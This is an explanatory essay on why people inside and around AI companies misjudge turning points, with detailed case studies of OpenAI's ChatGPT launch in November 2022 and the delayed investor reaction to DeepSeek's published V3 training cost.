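# Delayed and mistaken recognition of AI turning points by the people involved

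## What counts as recognising a turning point in time

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, wrote in *Reflections* in January 2025 that the company had always expected a tipping point in artificial intelligence but "didn't know what the moment would be". Misjudgements about such moments are common in the recent history of AI. Developers have released products they thought minor that went on to reshape the industry, and enthusiasts have announced breakthroughs that never came. This matters because many plans for handling advanced AI depend on somebody noticing the important event in time to act.

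A turning point is an event after which developments took a markedly different course from the one they would otherwise have taken. A famous event does not qualify if a competitor would have brought about the same changes a month later. Deciding whether an event qualifies therefore means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Social scientists who study "critical junctures", such as the Reformation or the Industrial Revolution, also require that the change leave a lasting legacy. Their critics answer that institutions mostly change gradually, and that single events seldom divert a broad process very far.

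A participant is anyone whose decisions affect the event, including developers, company directors, rivals, investors, officials and heavy users. These people know very different things. An engineer may understand within hours what an investor learns from the newspapers weeks later, though the investor may be quicker to recognise public demand.

### Some AI terms

Most of these events concern language models. A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can do tasks such as summarising, translating and answering questions. When the model makes mistakes in training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it, so nobody writes its rules by hand. The first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report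 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts. ChatGPT consists of several such models behind a chat window.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer line by line. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rejected two as poor fits, and chose the coffee beans. The extra steps use more computing power for each question. In *2025*, his review of that year, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traces the approach to OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Nearly every other major laboratory has since adopted it.

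A coding agent is a language model set up to write code, run it and fix errors over many steps, with a person checking in occasionally. The AI company Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a widely used coding agent, in February 2025, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*.

### Ability, use and belief

A turning point in AI can be a change in what systems are able to do, in how many people use them, or in what people believe about them. One event can transform use while leaving ability about the same, and ChatGPT is the standard example. Its working name was "Chat With GPT-3.5", and by Altman's account OpenAI built it after seeing that developers enjoyed talking to a model through an existing OpenAI tool. The launch in November 2022 made that experience available to the public. Someone looking only for a jump in ability would have had little reason to see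 the launch as a turning point.

AI capabilities can also change without a change in use. Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, so for some weeks a model much more capable than earlier ones had almost no users.

Steady improvement in a model's ability can produce a fairly abrupt change in what people do with it, which partly answers the critics of sudden change. Writing in January 2026 about the coding models of the previous November, Willison (2026) described steady improvement that "tips across an invisible capability line", after which many harder problems come within reach at once. Suppose a job takes twenty steps and one uncorrected error spoils it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. An improvement of four percentage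 points per step thus turns a tool that usually fails into one that usually works. Real agents can correct some of their errors, so the actual figures will differ, but the effect will be in the same direction.

A turning point in belief differs from the other kinds because it consists of people coming to recognise something. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether those same people missed it, and more sense to ask how long after the facts the recognition came. In late January 2025, for example, investors sold technology shares heavily over a cost figure that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had published a month before. Their view of the model and the figure changed that day, although both were the same as before.

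### Measuring the delay

Recognition lag is the time between an event, or the publication of the facts about it, and when a named group starts treating it as important. Economists have long used the term for the time governments and central banks take to notice a shock, and they separately count the time spent deciding what to do. This distinction is also useful for AI, because a company that takes half a year to respond to a rival's product may still have seen at once that the product mattered.

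Economics also has the best-kept record of such lags. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) determines the months of the American economy's peaks and troughs. The NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* lists the twelve turning points from January 1980 to April 2020 and the date the committee announced each. The shortest lag was four months, for the peak of February 2020, when the collapse in activity was huge and widespread. The longest was 21 months, for the trough of March 1991. On average, the committee took a little over seven months to announce a peak and about fifteen to announce a trough.

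These lags are deliberate. The committee calls its approach "retrospective" in the NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* and waits until it has enough data that major revisions are unlikely. It has not changed an announced date since its creation in 1978. Many people will have suspected a recession long before the committee declared one, and some of them will also have suspected recessions that never arrived. Faster judgements are less reliable, but a group with money or safety at stake may reasonably accept more errors than a committee recording the history of the business cycle.

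AI has no such committee, so any figure for the lag has to be tied to a particular person or group. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did most to make its coding agent dependable, on 24 November 2025. Willison, an unusually attentive user, called the November models an inflection point 41 days later, on 4 January 2026. That lag is an upper limit, since he may have formed the opinion before he published it. Some of the delay was also time spent testing, as he and many others tried the new tools over the December holidays.

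### A label that later events must confirm

It is difficult to identify a turning point by asking people at the time whether they are at one. The computer scientist Jan Bergstra (2018) draws a distinction in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* that explains why. Taking a decision is an act with a definite product, such as a plan, a command or an answer to a question, and an observer can in principle establish that somebody is taking a decision while it is happening. A decisive action is one that turns out, in hindsight, to explain much of what followed or failed to follow. *Decision Taking as a Service* (2012) likewise counts a decision as a decisive action only if its consequences later prove decisive.

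Decisions and turning points can occur without each other. Bergstra borrows an example from earlier work, in which an American president's decision may be one step in a political process and have no decisive influence of its own. He also notes that some of the gravest human rights violations of the twentieth century seem to have had no well-organised decision behind them.

The same holds on a much smaller scale. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026) recalls that he wrote his last lines of code by hand some time in late 2025, after almost four decades of programming. He didn't know it then, and could hardly have known, because whether a line is his last depends on what he does afterwards. The philosopher Arthur Danto based a general argument on descriptions like this one, which are true of an event only because of what happened later.

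People can recognise a turning point in time, but the standard for doing so has to be lower than knowledge. Bergstra allows that a person may intend or expect an action to be decisive, but not that they can certify it as decisive on the spot. Participants recognise a turning point in time if they treat the event as important while they can still act on that judgement, and later events bear them out. So far, some current claims meet only the first condition. In November 2026, leaders in Silicon Valley were saying that AI had begun to drive change faster than people can keep up with, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*. This is evidence of what they believe, but whether they are right about the moment will become clear only in the following years.

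Developers have partly got around this problem by deciding in advance what they will treat as important. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which they have said they will take specified precautions. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated documents of this type in 2025. A test can show at the time that a model has crossed a threshold, but it can't show that the developer chose a threshold that will turn out to matter. A threshold for ability would not have identified ChatGPT as a turning point.

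### Four outcomes

Comparing what participants judged at the time with what followed gives four outcomes worth naming.

1. Participants recognise the turning point in time. Anthropic said on announcing Claude Mythos that the model was too dangerous to release, because it could work out how to exploit security flaws as well as find them, and seven months later Willison still counted models of that class among the year's inflection points.
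2. They miss it, judging the event minor and later judging it important. OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000; it had a million users within five days, in an account that Willison (2023) quotes.
3. They have a misplaced expectation: they expect the turning point, but from a different event or in a different respect. Altman was waiting for a tipping point and was surprised that a chatbot demonstration was it.
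4. They raise a false alarm, announcing a turning point that does not become one. In January 2025 rumours spread online that OpenAI had secretly built artificial general intelligence, a system at least equal to people in nearly all mental work, and Altman had to deny them, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*.

ChatGPT appears twice in that list, each time for different people. Each outcome describes how a particular group judged an event, so "the industry missed it" is nearly always too coarse. For example, the January rumours were a false alarm among OpenAI's followers, but the company's chief executive was right about them.

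In a fifth combination, people judge an event minor and it is minor, as with most software releases. This combination has no name because nobody remembers these cases. Leaving them out makes participants look worse than they are, since a collection of famous surprises omits the thousands of releases they correctly ignored. Leaving out false alarms has the opposite effect. Someone who calls every new model historic is no help in finding turning points, but will appear to have a perfect record if only missed ones are counted.

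The evidence for what people thought at the time varies considerably in quality. A dated post or a wager records an opinion before the outcome can influence it, although the public may learn of the wager only later. Memoirs lack this safeguard because they are written after the outcome is known. When Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI "always knew, abstractly" that a tipping point would come, he already knew what had happened. His claim is still believable, because the founders set up the company believing that general AI was possible, but it is too vague to count as a successful forecast. His admission of surprise deserves more trust because it is less flattering to him.

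### Stories in which people know

A scenario is a narrative of one possible future, written to explore consequences and choices. Some scenarios give little detail, such as the four that Bengio and colleagues present, which were developed by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and describe AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to sharp acceleration. Others read more like fiction, with executives and officials who learn of a new system, understand what it means, and argue about what to do before it is too late.

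In stories of the latter sort, the characters usually reach this understanding easily. The plot depends on it, because a president who has not noticed the decisive moment cannot make the decisive choice. But good evidence for a forecast of what AI will be able to do does not support a forecast of who will realise it, and when. If the people who build, fund and govern AI have often misjudged which events would matter, how far should anyone trust stories in which they recognise the turning point in time?

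## ChatGPT inside OpenAI, November 2022

OpenAI spent most of 2022 preparing to launch GPT-4 rather than ChatGPT. The new language model finished training in August, and the company planned to release it early in 2023 along with a few chatbots that would let the public try it. People at OpenAI expected GPT-4 to be a turning point. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its president, remembers that the staff had no doubt about how much it would matter. It "clearly was going to change the world", he said in 2026 in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*.

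The chatbot that became ChatGPT ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. Kahn (2023) reported in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, eight weeks after the launch, that a team started building it in early 2022, largely because conversations would supply constant feedback for improving the model. Testers were unsure what to talk to it about, so OpenAI switched to expert chatbots for particular professions, then found that it lacked the right data to train them. Brockman told Kahn that going back to the general chatbot was almost a last resort, and that he had not known whether it would work. In a February 2023 interview with Forbes, quoted by Willison (2025), he said, "None of us were that enamored by it."

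In mid-November executives told staff to release the chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some employees because GPT-4 was nearly ready, Roose reported in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (2023), a New York Times column that drew on several current and former employees. Some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought public use of an old model would help them improve the new one. OpenAI reused a chat interface it had developed for a demonstration to Bill Gates earlier that year, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023).

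### Forecasts before the launch

Two reports of how many users the staff expected don't quite match. The betting pool with a highest guess of 100,000 comes from *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI*, an Atlantic article by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel that Willison quotes. They interviewed ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, but credit the story of the pool to only one of them. A year later, The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) described an internal Slack poll in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, which colleagues called wildly optimistic.

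These may have been two separate polls, or one poll that people remembered differently. Neither article reproduces the messages. In both versions, nearly all the guesses were 100,000 or lower.

On the evening of 29 November, over drinks with the team, Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes", according to a New York Times report excerpted by the blog New Savanna (2023). People were still arguing that night about whether to launch. Mark Chen, now chief research officer, recalled on a podcast produced by OpenAI (2025) that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

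Nick Turley, who ran the product, thought of the launch as a chore to finish before the holidays. He planned to release the chatbot, go home, and come back afterwards to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. He told The Verge that he would never have shipped it just before a holiday week if he had known it would be a big deal. Many employees outside the project, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

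Only one of these expectations was public on launch day. Altman announced ChatGPT on Twitter on 30 November, in a thread that Willison reproduces. He called it an early demo with many limitations, but also wrote that language interfaces "are going to be a big deal, i think". He was right about the general direction, but he gave no date and made no such claim about ChatGPT itself.

### A million users in five days

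ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days. That was ten times the highest guess reported by the Atlantic and 20 to 100 times the usual guesses reported by The Verge. Two people with knowledge of the figures told Roose that two months after the launch it had more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The more famous figure of 100 million users in two months came from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the lower number much more reliable because Similarweb relies partly on data from browser extensions.

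ChatGPT kept growing. More than 300 million people used it every week by the end of 2024, and 700 million by August 2025, according to Rachitsky in *Inside ChatGPT*. Brockman put the number at about a billion in 2026.

The people at OpenAI most closely involved in running ChatGPT recognised its importance within days. Liam Fedus, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that he realised it the day after the release. Turley said on OpenAI's podcast that on the first day he wondered whether the dashboard was broken, and on the second he put the traffic down to a local craze among Japanese Reddit users. On the third he accepted that ChatGPT had gone viral but was sure it would die off, and by the fourth he thought it would change the world.

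It is harder to establish when Altman himself recognised that ChatGPT's popularity would last, because two accounts conflict and both were given more than two years after the launch. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, he recalls that traffic fell every night, that colleagues then declared the craze over, and that each following day brought a higher peak. He says that by the fifth day he recognised a pattern he had seen at start-ups such as Airbnb and Dropbox, and called the company together to warn everybody about what was coming. But Andrew Mayne, the podcast's host, who was at OpenAI then, remembers Altman telling staff at the Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, that it had been exciting to watch but was going to die down. Mayne thinks everyone there felt the same. Turley and Chen were sitting with Mayne when he told the story, and neither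 objected.

### What OpenAI misjudged

OpenAI's staff had a fairly accurate idea of what the model behind ChatGPT could do. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020 and InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions, in January 2022. Software developers could already build these models into their own programs. The researchers tuned ChatGPT using nearly the same method as InstructGPT, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people say which of the model's responses to a prompt they prefer, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. For ChatGPT, the team added examples of conversation and adjusted the process slightly.

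Four of the people who built ChatGPT discussed it with Heaven (2023) in March 2023 for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that its raw abilities did not differ substantially from those of earlier models on standard benchmarks. Jan Leike, who led the team working on making models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. ChatGPT was already famous by the time of these interviews, and its makers could easily have called it a breakthrough, which makes their modesty more credible.

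ChatGPT's developers underestimated the effect of the changes they had made. Fedus said the conversational examples turned out to help a great deal, and Schulman thought ChatGPT was better at working out what a user meant. Benchmarks of the time measured neither well. Sutskever's ten questions were also a poor guide to public reaction. On the first day, Kahn reports, a programmer asked ChatGPT to find faults in his code, a food blogger asked for a healthy recipe for chocolate-chip cookies, and an engineer asked for a *Seinfeld* script. A model that failed half of Sutskever's difficult questions might still do these tasks well enough to impress the people asking.

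Staff made larger errors in predicting the public's response. They misjudged how many people would use ChatGPT and for how long, and they expected the excitement to start with a different model. On ChatGPT's first anniversary, Brockman wrote in a post quoted in Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one* that the team had thought the "real moment of excitement" would be GPT-4. In 2026 he still called this "my prediction error". GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so Brockman had expected the right kind of event but was wrong about its date by three and a half months. Colleagues who thought a chatbot would be dull missed the turning point altogether.

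Underestimating how many people will use a model can also lead a company to underestimate its safety problems. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team had not considered ChatGPT a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and produced the same bad outputs. After external testers and OpenAI staff tried to make the model misbehave, the team applied the same standard as for earlier releases. This was sensible for a model with roughly the same users as before, but ChatGPT gained tens of millions of new ones. Known faults, such as bias and how easily users could trick the model into breaking its rules, suddenly became urgent. Schulman also admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and that OpenAI might have chosen some of its training data differently.

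For the same reason, OpenAI had made few practical preparations. It ran out of specialised chips and database connections, and even its login system was overloaded. Engineers took computing power from other projects, and for a while the site showed a short poem about the outage to visitors who couldn't get in. Altman thinks the company was lucky that GPT-3.5 wasn't better, because GPT-4 would have attracted even more people.

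### Why the staff expected so little

Agarwal gave Heaven the best-known explanation: "We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be". Chen made a similar point in 2025, saying that people who build a model get used to each new ability too quickly to see it as a newcomer would. In February 2023, Roose had reported that daily exposure to advanced systems had desensitised some employees, who thought a chatbot based on a two-year-old model might seem boring.

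Having used GPT-4 also made it harder for OpenAI's staff to judge how ChatGPT would look to the public. Brockman says that whenever a new model arrives, the staff see nothing but flaws in the previous one, and Altman recalls that GPT-3.5 no longer seemed very good to people who had used its successor. The public had never seen GPT-4, and most people in November 2022 would have compared ChatGPT with a voice assistant or the chatbot on a bank's website.

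Familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because outsiders who had not spent months with GPT-4 were also lukewarm and gave OpenAI little reason to expect a sensation. OpenAI paid about 200 people to test the chatbot, which Brockman now cites as a sign that demand looked weak. The team also gave it to about 50 friends and relatives, and Turley wrote to each of them every day to ask how it was going. Fedus recalls that around 10% used it daily. A chatbot demonstration at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 attracted almost no interest.

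The tests may not have captured how users influenced one another. After the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of other people's conversations. The chatbot was free and had no waiting list, so anyone who saw a screenshot could try it immediately. Having fifty friends test a product separately can't show what happens when millions share it with each other, and experiments on popularity have found that this kind of imitation makes hits hard to predict. Three months after the launch, Leike told Heaven that the team did not know what was driving the chatbot's popularity.

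Two of the testers, friends of the team who had both founded companies, kept ChatGPT open for 12 to 16 hours a day, and Fedus said the trial had given him confidence that people might really enjoy it. But according to The Verge, the team only later saw the daily users as evidence of staying power. Before the launch, the same usage could also have meant that a few enthusiasts would love the product and everyone else would ignore it.

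The recent history of chatbots also justified low expectations. Meta had released BlenderBot a few months earlier, and it flopped. In November, Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, after three days because it had produced false research. Fedus knew of so many failed attempts at a general-purpose chatbot that he thought the odds were against this one. A few tens of thousands of users was therefore a reasonable best guess, but people seem to have been too certain of it. Since a rare chatbot might take off, a million users deserved a small probability, yet staff on Slack apparently treated that number as absurd.

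### Whether "low-key" was sincere

OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", meaning a public release presented as a trial to gather feedback. It may have chosen the phrase partly to encourage patience with faults. Managers told employees not to describe the release as a product launch, according to an article excerpted in Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, and Fedus told Heaven that the team did not want to oversell a modest advance. Kahn mentions a more cynical possibility, that the release's timing was related to the large investment OpenAI was then raising. The company told him this was a coincidence.

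Altman tried to manage expectations after ChatGPT succeeded. In December 2022, Brockman tweeted that it had reached two million users, and Altman asked him to delete the tweet because he thought it unwise to advertise such rapid growth. Two people familiar with Altman's views told Roose that he worried about a backlash from regulators and inflated hopes for later models. But Altman already knew the user figures by then, so his behaviour in December is poor evidence of what he had expected in November.

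The private forecasts are much better evidence. People have no need to manage expectations in a bet with their colleagues, and Brockman made his prediction of 5,000 likes to the team that had built the chatbot. Turley would have planned a different December if he had hoped for a hit, and someone expecting many users would presumably have checked the login system. On the first anniversary, Fedus wrote that outsiders probably thought the staff were joking about the label, but that the staff had meant it. The label probably also served to protect them from embarrassment, but they did expect a small response.

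Altman's account has changed somewhat over time. In January 2023 he told investors that he would have expected "maybe one order of magnitude less of everything". For the first five days, that would have meant about 100,000 users, the same as the highest guess in the betting pool. In 2025 he told Stratechery that many colleagues had expected a flop and that he had thought ChatGPT would do well, though nobody had foreseen how well. The two statements are compatible if Altman was one of the optimists and they also guessed too low by a factor of ten.

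In 2025, Altman also gave a new reason for the early release. He said that releasing GPT-4 and a chat window together would have felt to many people like a machine passing the Turing test, meaning that a judge couldn't tell its conversation from a person's. Releasing the chat window first, with a weaker model, would soften the shock. Roose's column and Heaven's interviews, both from early 2023, mention feedback, and Roose adds the fear of competitors, but neither includes this reason. Altman may well have had it in mind at the time. If so, he expected a chatbot to cause a great stir, but only once it ran on GPT-4.

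The accounts also disagree about who made the decision. Altman says that most people were against launching and that he finally told them to go ahead. Fedus and Christina Kim, another researcher, give Schulman the deciding vote, with Altman on his side. People's memories of who backed a success are especially likely to become more flattering over time, so the early reports should count for more. But even those reports record what people said after they knew the result. Apart from Altman's launch-day thread, no published document from before the launch shows what its author expected.

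### What the directors knew

Some members of OpenAI's board did not know about ChatGPT before its release. Two former members testified to this in the spring of 2026, in a lawsuit that co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman and the company. Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had breached their duty to use the non-profit's assets for its charitable mission.

Helen Toner, who joined OpenAI's board in 2021, said in a recorded deposition that she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) gives the same account. Local News Matters (2026) instead connects Toner's remark about being uninformed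 to the later release of GPT-4, when she learned that Microsoft had put out a version without a joint safety board's approval. She may have meant both episodes.

Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's launch "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). It was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside the company. In hindsight, she also called the launch a "whole massive thing", but on 29 November OpenAI's president expected one moderately popular thread.

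Both witnesses had some stake in the dispute. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and has four children with him. OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly pointed out differences between her answers in court and in her deposition. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Musk's lawyers played her recording. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* report. But the case was about OpenAI's charitable duties, so the verdict does not settle what the directors knew in 2022. Their testimony on that point is believable, since they agree and many employees had missed the launch as well.

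It is less clear why nobody told them. Toner concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. A more innocent explanation is that executives saw ChatGPT as a demonstration of an old model and did not think it worth a director's time. Both may be true, and executives in the habit of telling the board little would have found it easiest to do so with a release that seemed unimportant. The directors could begin to recognize the release's importance only when they saw the screenshots, which was too late to ask for more preparation or a later date.

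### Meta, Google and Anthropic

In a passage quoted by New Savanna, New York Times reporters who spoke to more than 80 executives and researchers found that the technology giants all had conversational systems at some stage of development. The companies had moved slowly because they feared rogue chatbots and economic and legal trouble. Google had not opened LaMDA, its main conversational model, to the general public. Meta had taken more risk by releasing Galactica, and was criticized for it.

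Google's caution, if it was a mistake, was a different one from OpenAI's. Google took chatbots seriously enough to hold one back for fear of the damage it could do, but it seems to have underestimated how readily people would forgive errors. People forgave them in a free demonstration by a company with a few hundred employees, and might not have done so in a Google product. Agarwal observed in March 2023 that a single false statement became a major issue when Google and Microsoft brought chatbots to search. Google may therefore have been right about its own position even if it misjudged the market. The modest label may also have helped ChatGPT escape Galactica's fate, so OpenAI's low expectations may have contributed a little to its success.

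The launch quickly led Google to change course. By 25 January 2023, eight weeks later, it had reportedly declared a "code red", and it was soon rushing many of its own AI products towards release. The leaders of the other large companies also changed course and set aside worries about safety, at least for a time. Some people at these companies complained to Roose that the technology in ChatGPT was not really new. They were right, as Schulman and Leike confirmed a month later, but ChatGPT had attracted its 30 million users for other reasons.

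Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, also had an unreleased chatbot, called Claude. Hao and Warzel reported that rumours about it were part of the reason OpenAI hurried. In October 2023 Toner and her co-authors praised Anthropic for deliberately holding Claude back until another company had released something comparable, to avoid feeding AI hype. If that was the motive, Anthropic's leaders predicted the strength of the public's reaction to a chatbot better than OpenAI's did. But the praise came almost a year after ChatGPT had shown how strong that reaction could be, and Anthropic's private forecasts from 2022 have not become public as OpenAI's have.

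Because so many similar systems were close to release, it is uncertain how much the 30 November launch changed. OpenAI hoped to release GPT-4 in January, and Altman believes a chatbot based on that model would have caused an even greater sensation. Without ChatGPT, the rush into AI products would probably have begun a few months later, and the staff who were waiting for GPT-4 would have been right. The early launch did change the order of events. By the time GPT-4 came out in March, Microsoft had already agreed to invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI, and Google had been on alert for at least seven weeks.

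## DeepSeek's cost figure, December 2024 to January 2025

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer owned by a hedge fund, published the training cost of its V3 language model, about $5.6 million, on 26 December 2024, but most people took a month to react. On Monday 27 January 2025, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI developers use, fell by almost 17%. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, put the loss at nearly $600 billion and blamed DeepSeek.

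| Date | Event | Time before Nvidia's fall |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek releases V2, and larger Chinese companies cut their prices | More than 8 months |
| 25 December 2024 | V3 appears online without documentation | 33 days |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek publishes the V3 report, including the cost | 32 days |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3 | 7 days |
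| 25–26 January 2025 | More than a million people download DeepSeek's app | 1–2 days |
| 27 January 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall by about 17% | – |

For investors as a group, the recognition lag was therefore 32 days from the V3 report and seven days from R1. American stock exchanges were open on 18 days between the report and the fall. They were open on four days between R1 and the fall, because 20 January was a public holiday.

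### The price war of 2024

DeepSeek had already made its models cheaper to run with V2, which Asia Business Daily dates to May 2024. V2 used two techniques to reduce running costs. The first was a refined "mixture of experts", which divides a model into many small parts and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The second compressed what the model must hold in memory about the text so far. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, these savings set off a price war among Chinese developers. CIW's *DeepSeek and the Reluctant Disruptor* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all followed DeepSeek in cutting prices.

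DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that July that he was "very surprised" by this, according to a translation published by MR Online. He said the company had calculated its costs and set its prices accordingly, and had not expected the subject to be so sensitive. He was talking about V2, and no comparable statement about V3 or R1 has come to light. By September 2025 he had largely disappeared from public view. After V2 he must have known that people cared about costs, but he may still not have expected an American company to lose a record amount of market value in a day.

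DeepSeek's Chinese competitors thus responded to its low costs more than eight months before American investors did. They seem to have responded mostly as commercial rivals, matching its prices without taking much interest in its research. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues in *DeepSeek* (2025), the company rarely came up in China's AI community before December 2024.

### How DeepSeek calculated $5.576 million

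The figure comes from a short calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted the GPU hours used in training, where one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market as a less powerful version of the H100.

| Stage of training | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
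|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training, which shapes how the model responds | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The main training covered 14.8 trillion tokens at 180,000 GPU hours per trillion, which gives the 2,664,000 hours in the table. On DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips, that is about 54 days. The price of $2 an hour is an assumption, but doubling it would only raise the total to about $11 million.

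On 27 January, Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, considered whether the number of hours was believable. He compared the arithmetic needed for each token with the maximum speed of the cluster. On his figures, chips running at full speed would have finished the main training in about 700,000 GPU hours. DeepSeek reported nearly four times as many, which leaves ample room for the inefficiency of real training runs. Thompson concluded that the doubters had the burden of proof.

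Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, was one of those doubters. He had told CNBC the week before that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang had misread an analyst's post about a broader family of Nvidia chips that includes the H800. Even if Wang was right, DeepSeek could have owned 50,000 chips and trained one model on 2,048 of them.

DeepSeek said in the same paragraph that the total covers only the final training of V3 and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one component of a model to find out how much it contributes. The total also leaves out salaries, the price of the chips, and the cost of developing an early R1-series model from which V3 had learned some of its reasoning.

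Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the non-profit institute Ai2, tried to estimate the costs outside DeepSeek's published figure in early January, before R1 came out. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects, he guessed that the experiments behind V3's main training had used two to four times as much computing power as the published total. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would add $11 million to $22 million. He put the cost of running DeepSeek for a year closer to $500 million, but admitted he knew little about business costs in China.

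DeepSeek was still very efficient. Meta had used 30.8 million GPU hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, about 11 times as many as V3 needed, and V3 appeared to be the better model. Comparisons in dollars tend to exaggerate the gap. The Stanford AI Index put the Llama model's computing cost at about $170 million, or 30 times DeepSeek's figure, but at the $2 per GPU hour used in DeepSeek's figure, it would have cost about $62 million.

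### From V3 to R1

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model on problems with known answers, using an algorithm that rewarded correct answers. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 39.2% for V3 and 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek charged software developers $2.19 per million tokens of R1's output. OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from its closest model, according to Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

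In January 2025 DeepSeek had not published a training cost for R1. Some journalists distinguished R1 from V3, including at Fortune (2025), which on 28 January correctly gave the figure of less than $6 million as V3's training cost and described V3 as R1's precursor. Others conflated the two models. In an article the day before, Kahn wrote that both had been trained at a fraction of the usual cost. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper from more than a year later, still gives under $6 million as R1's reported training cost.

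DeepSeek published its first cost estimate for R1, $294,000, in the journal Nature in September 2025, CTV News reported. DeepSeek again assumed a price of $2 per GPU hour. It used about 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, a preliminary version trained by trial and error alone. R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing examples for it took another 5,000.

News reports contrasted this sum with the far larger ones reported for American models, but it covers only the last stage of training. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* noted that it excludes the much higher cost of V3. The two costs add up to about $5.87 million, so anyone who wrote that R1 cost less than $6 million was roughly right by accident. That total still has the omissions described earlier.

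The mix-up matters more for the recognition lag, because the cost figure had been public for 32 days when investors reacted to it. If it had been published with R1, the lag would have been a week.

### Who noticed the figure, and when

Specialists noticed the cost figure at once. On the day the report came out, Willison (2024) called the training cost "by far the most interesting detail" in it and compared it with Llama. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a post the same day, reproduced by Maginative, that DeepSeek had trained a leading model on "a joke of a budget". He added that the model still had to do well in informal testing. A specialist newsletter item, *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, suggested that V3 might "change the equation for training costs".

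Altman also seems to have noticed DeepSeek's release. On 27 December he posted that it is "(relatively) easy to copy something that you know works", and much harder to do something new. He named nobody, but readers took the post as a criticism of DeepSeek. If they were right, he had seen the release within a day and considered it an imitation, which would explain a lack of alarm.

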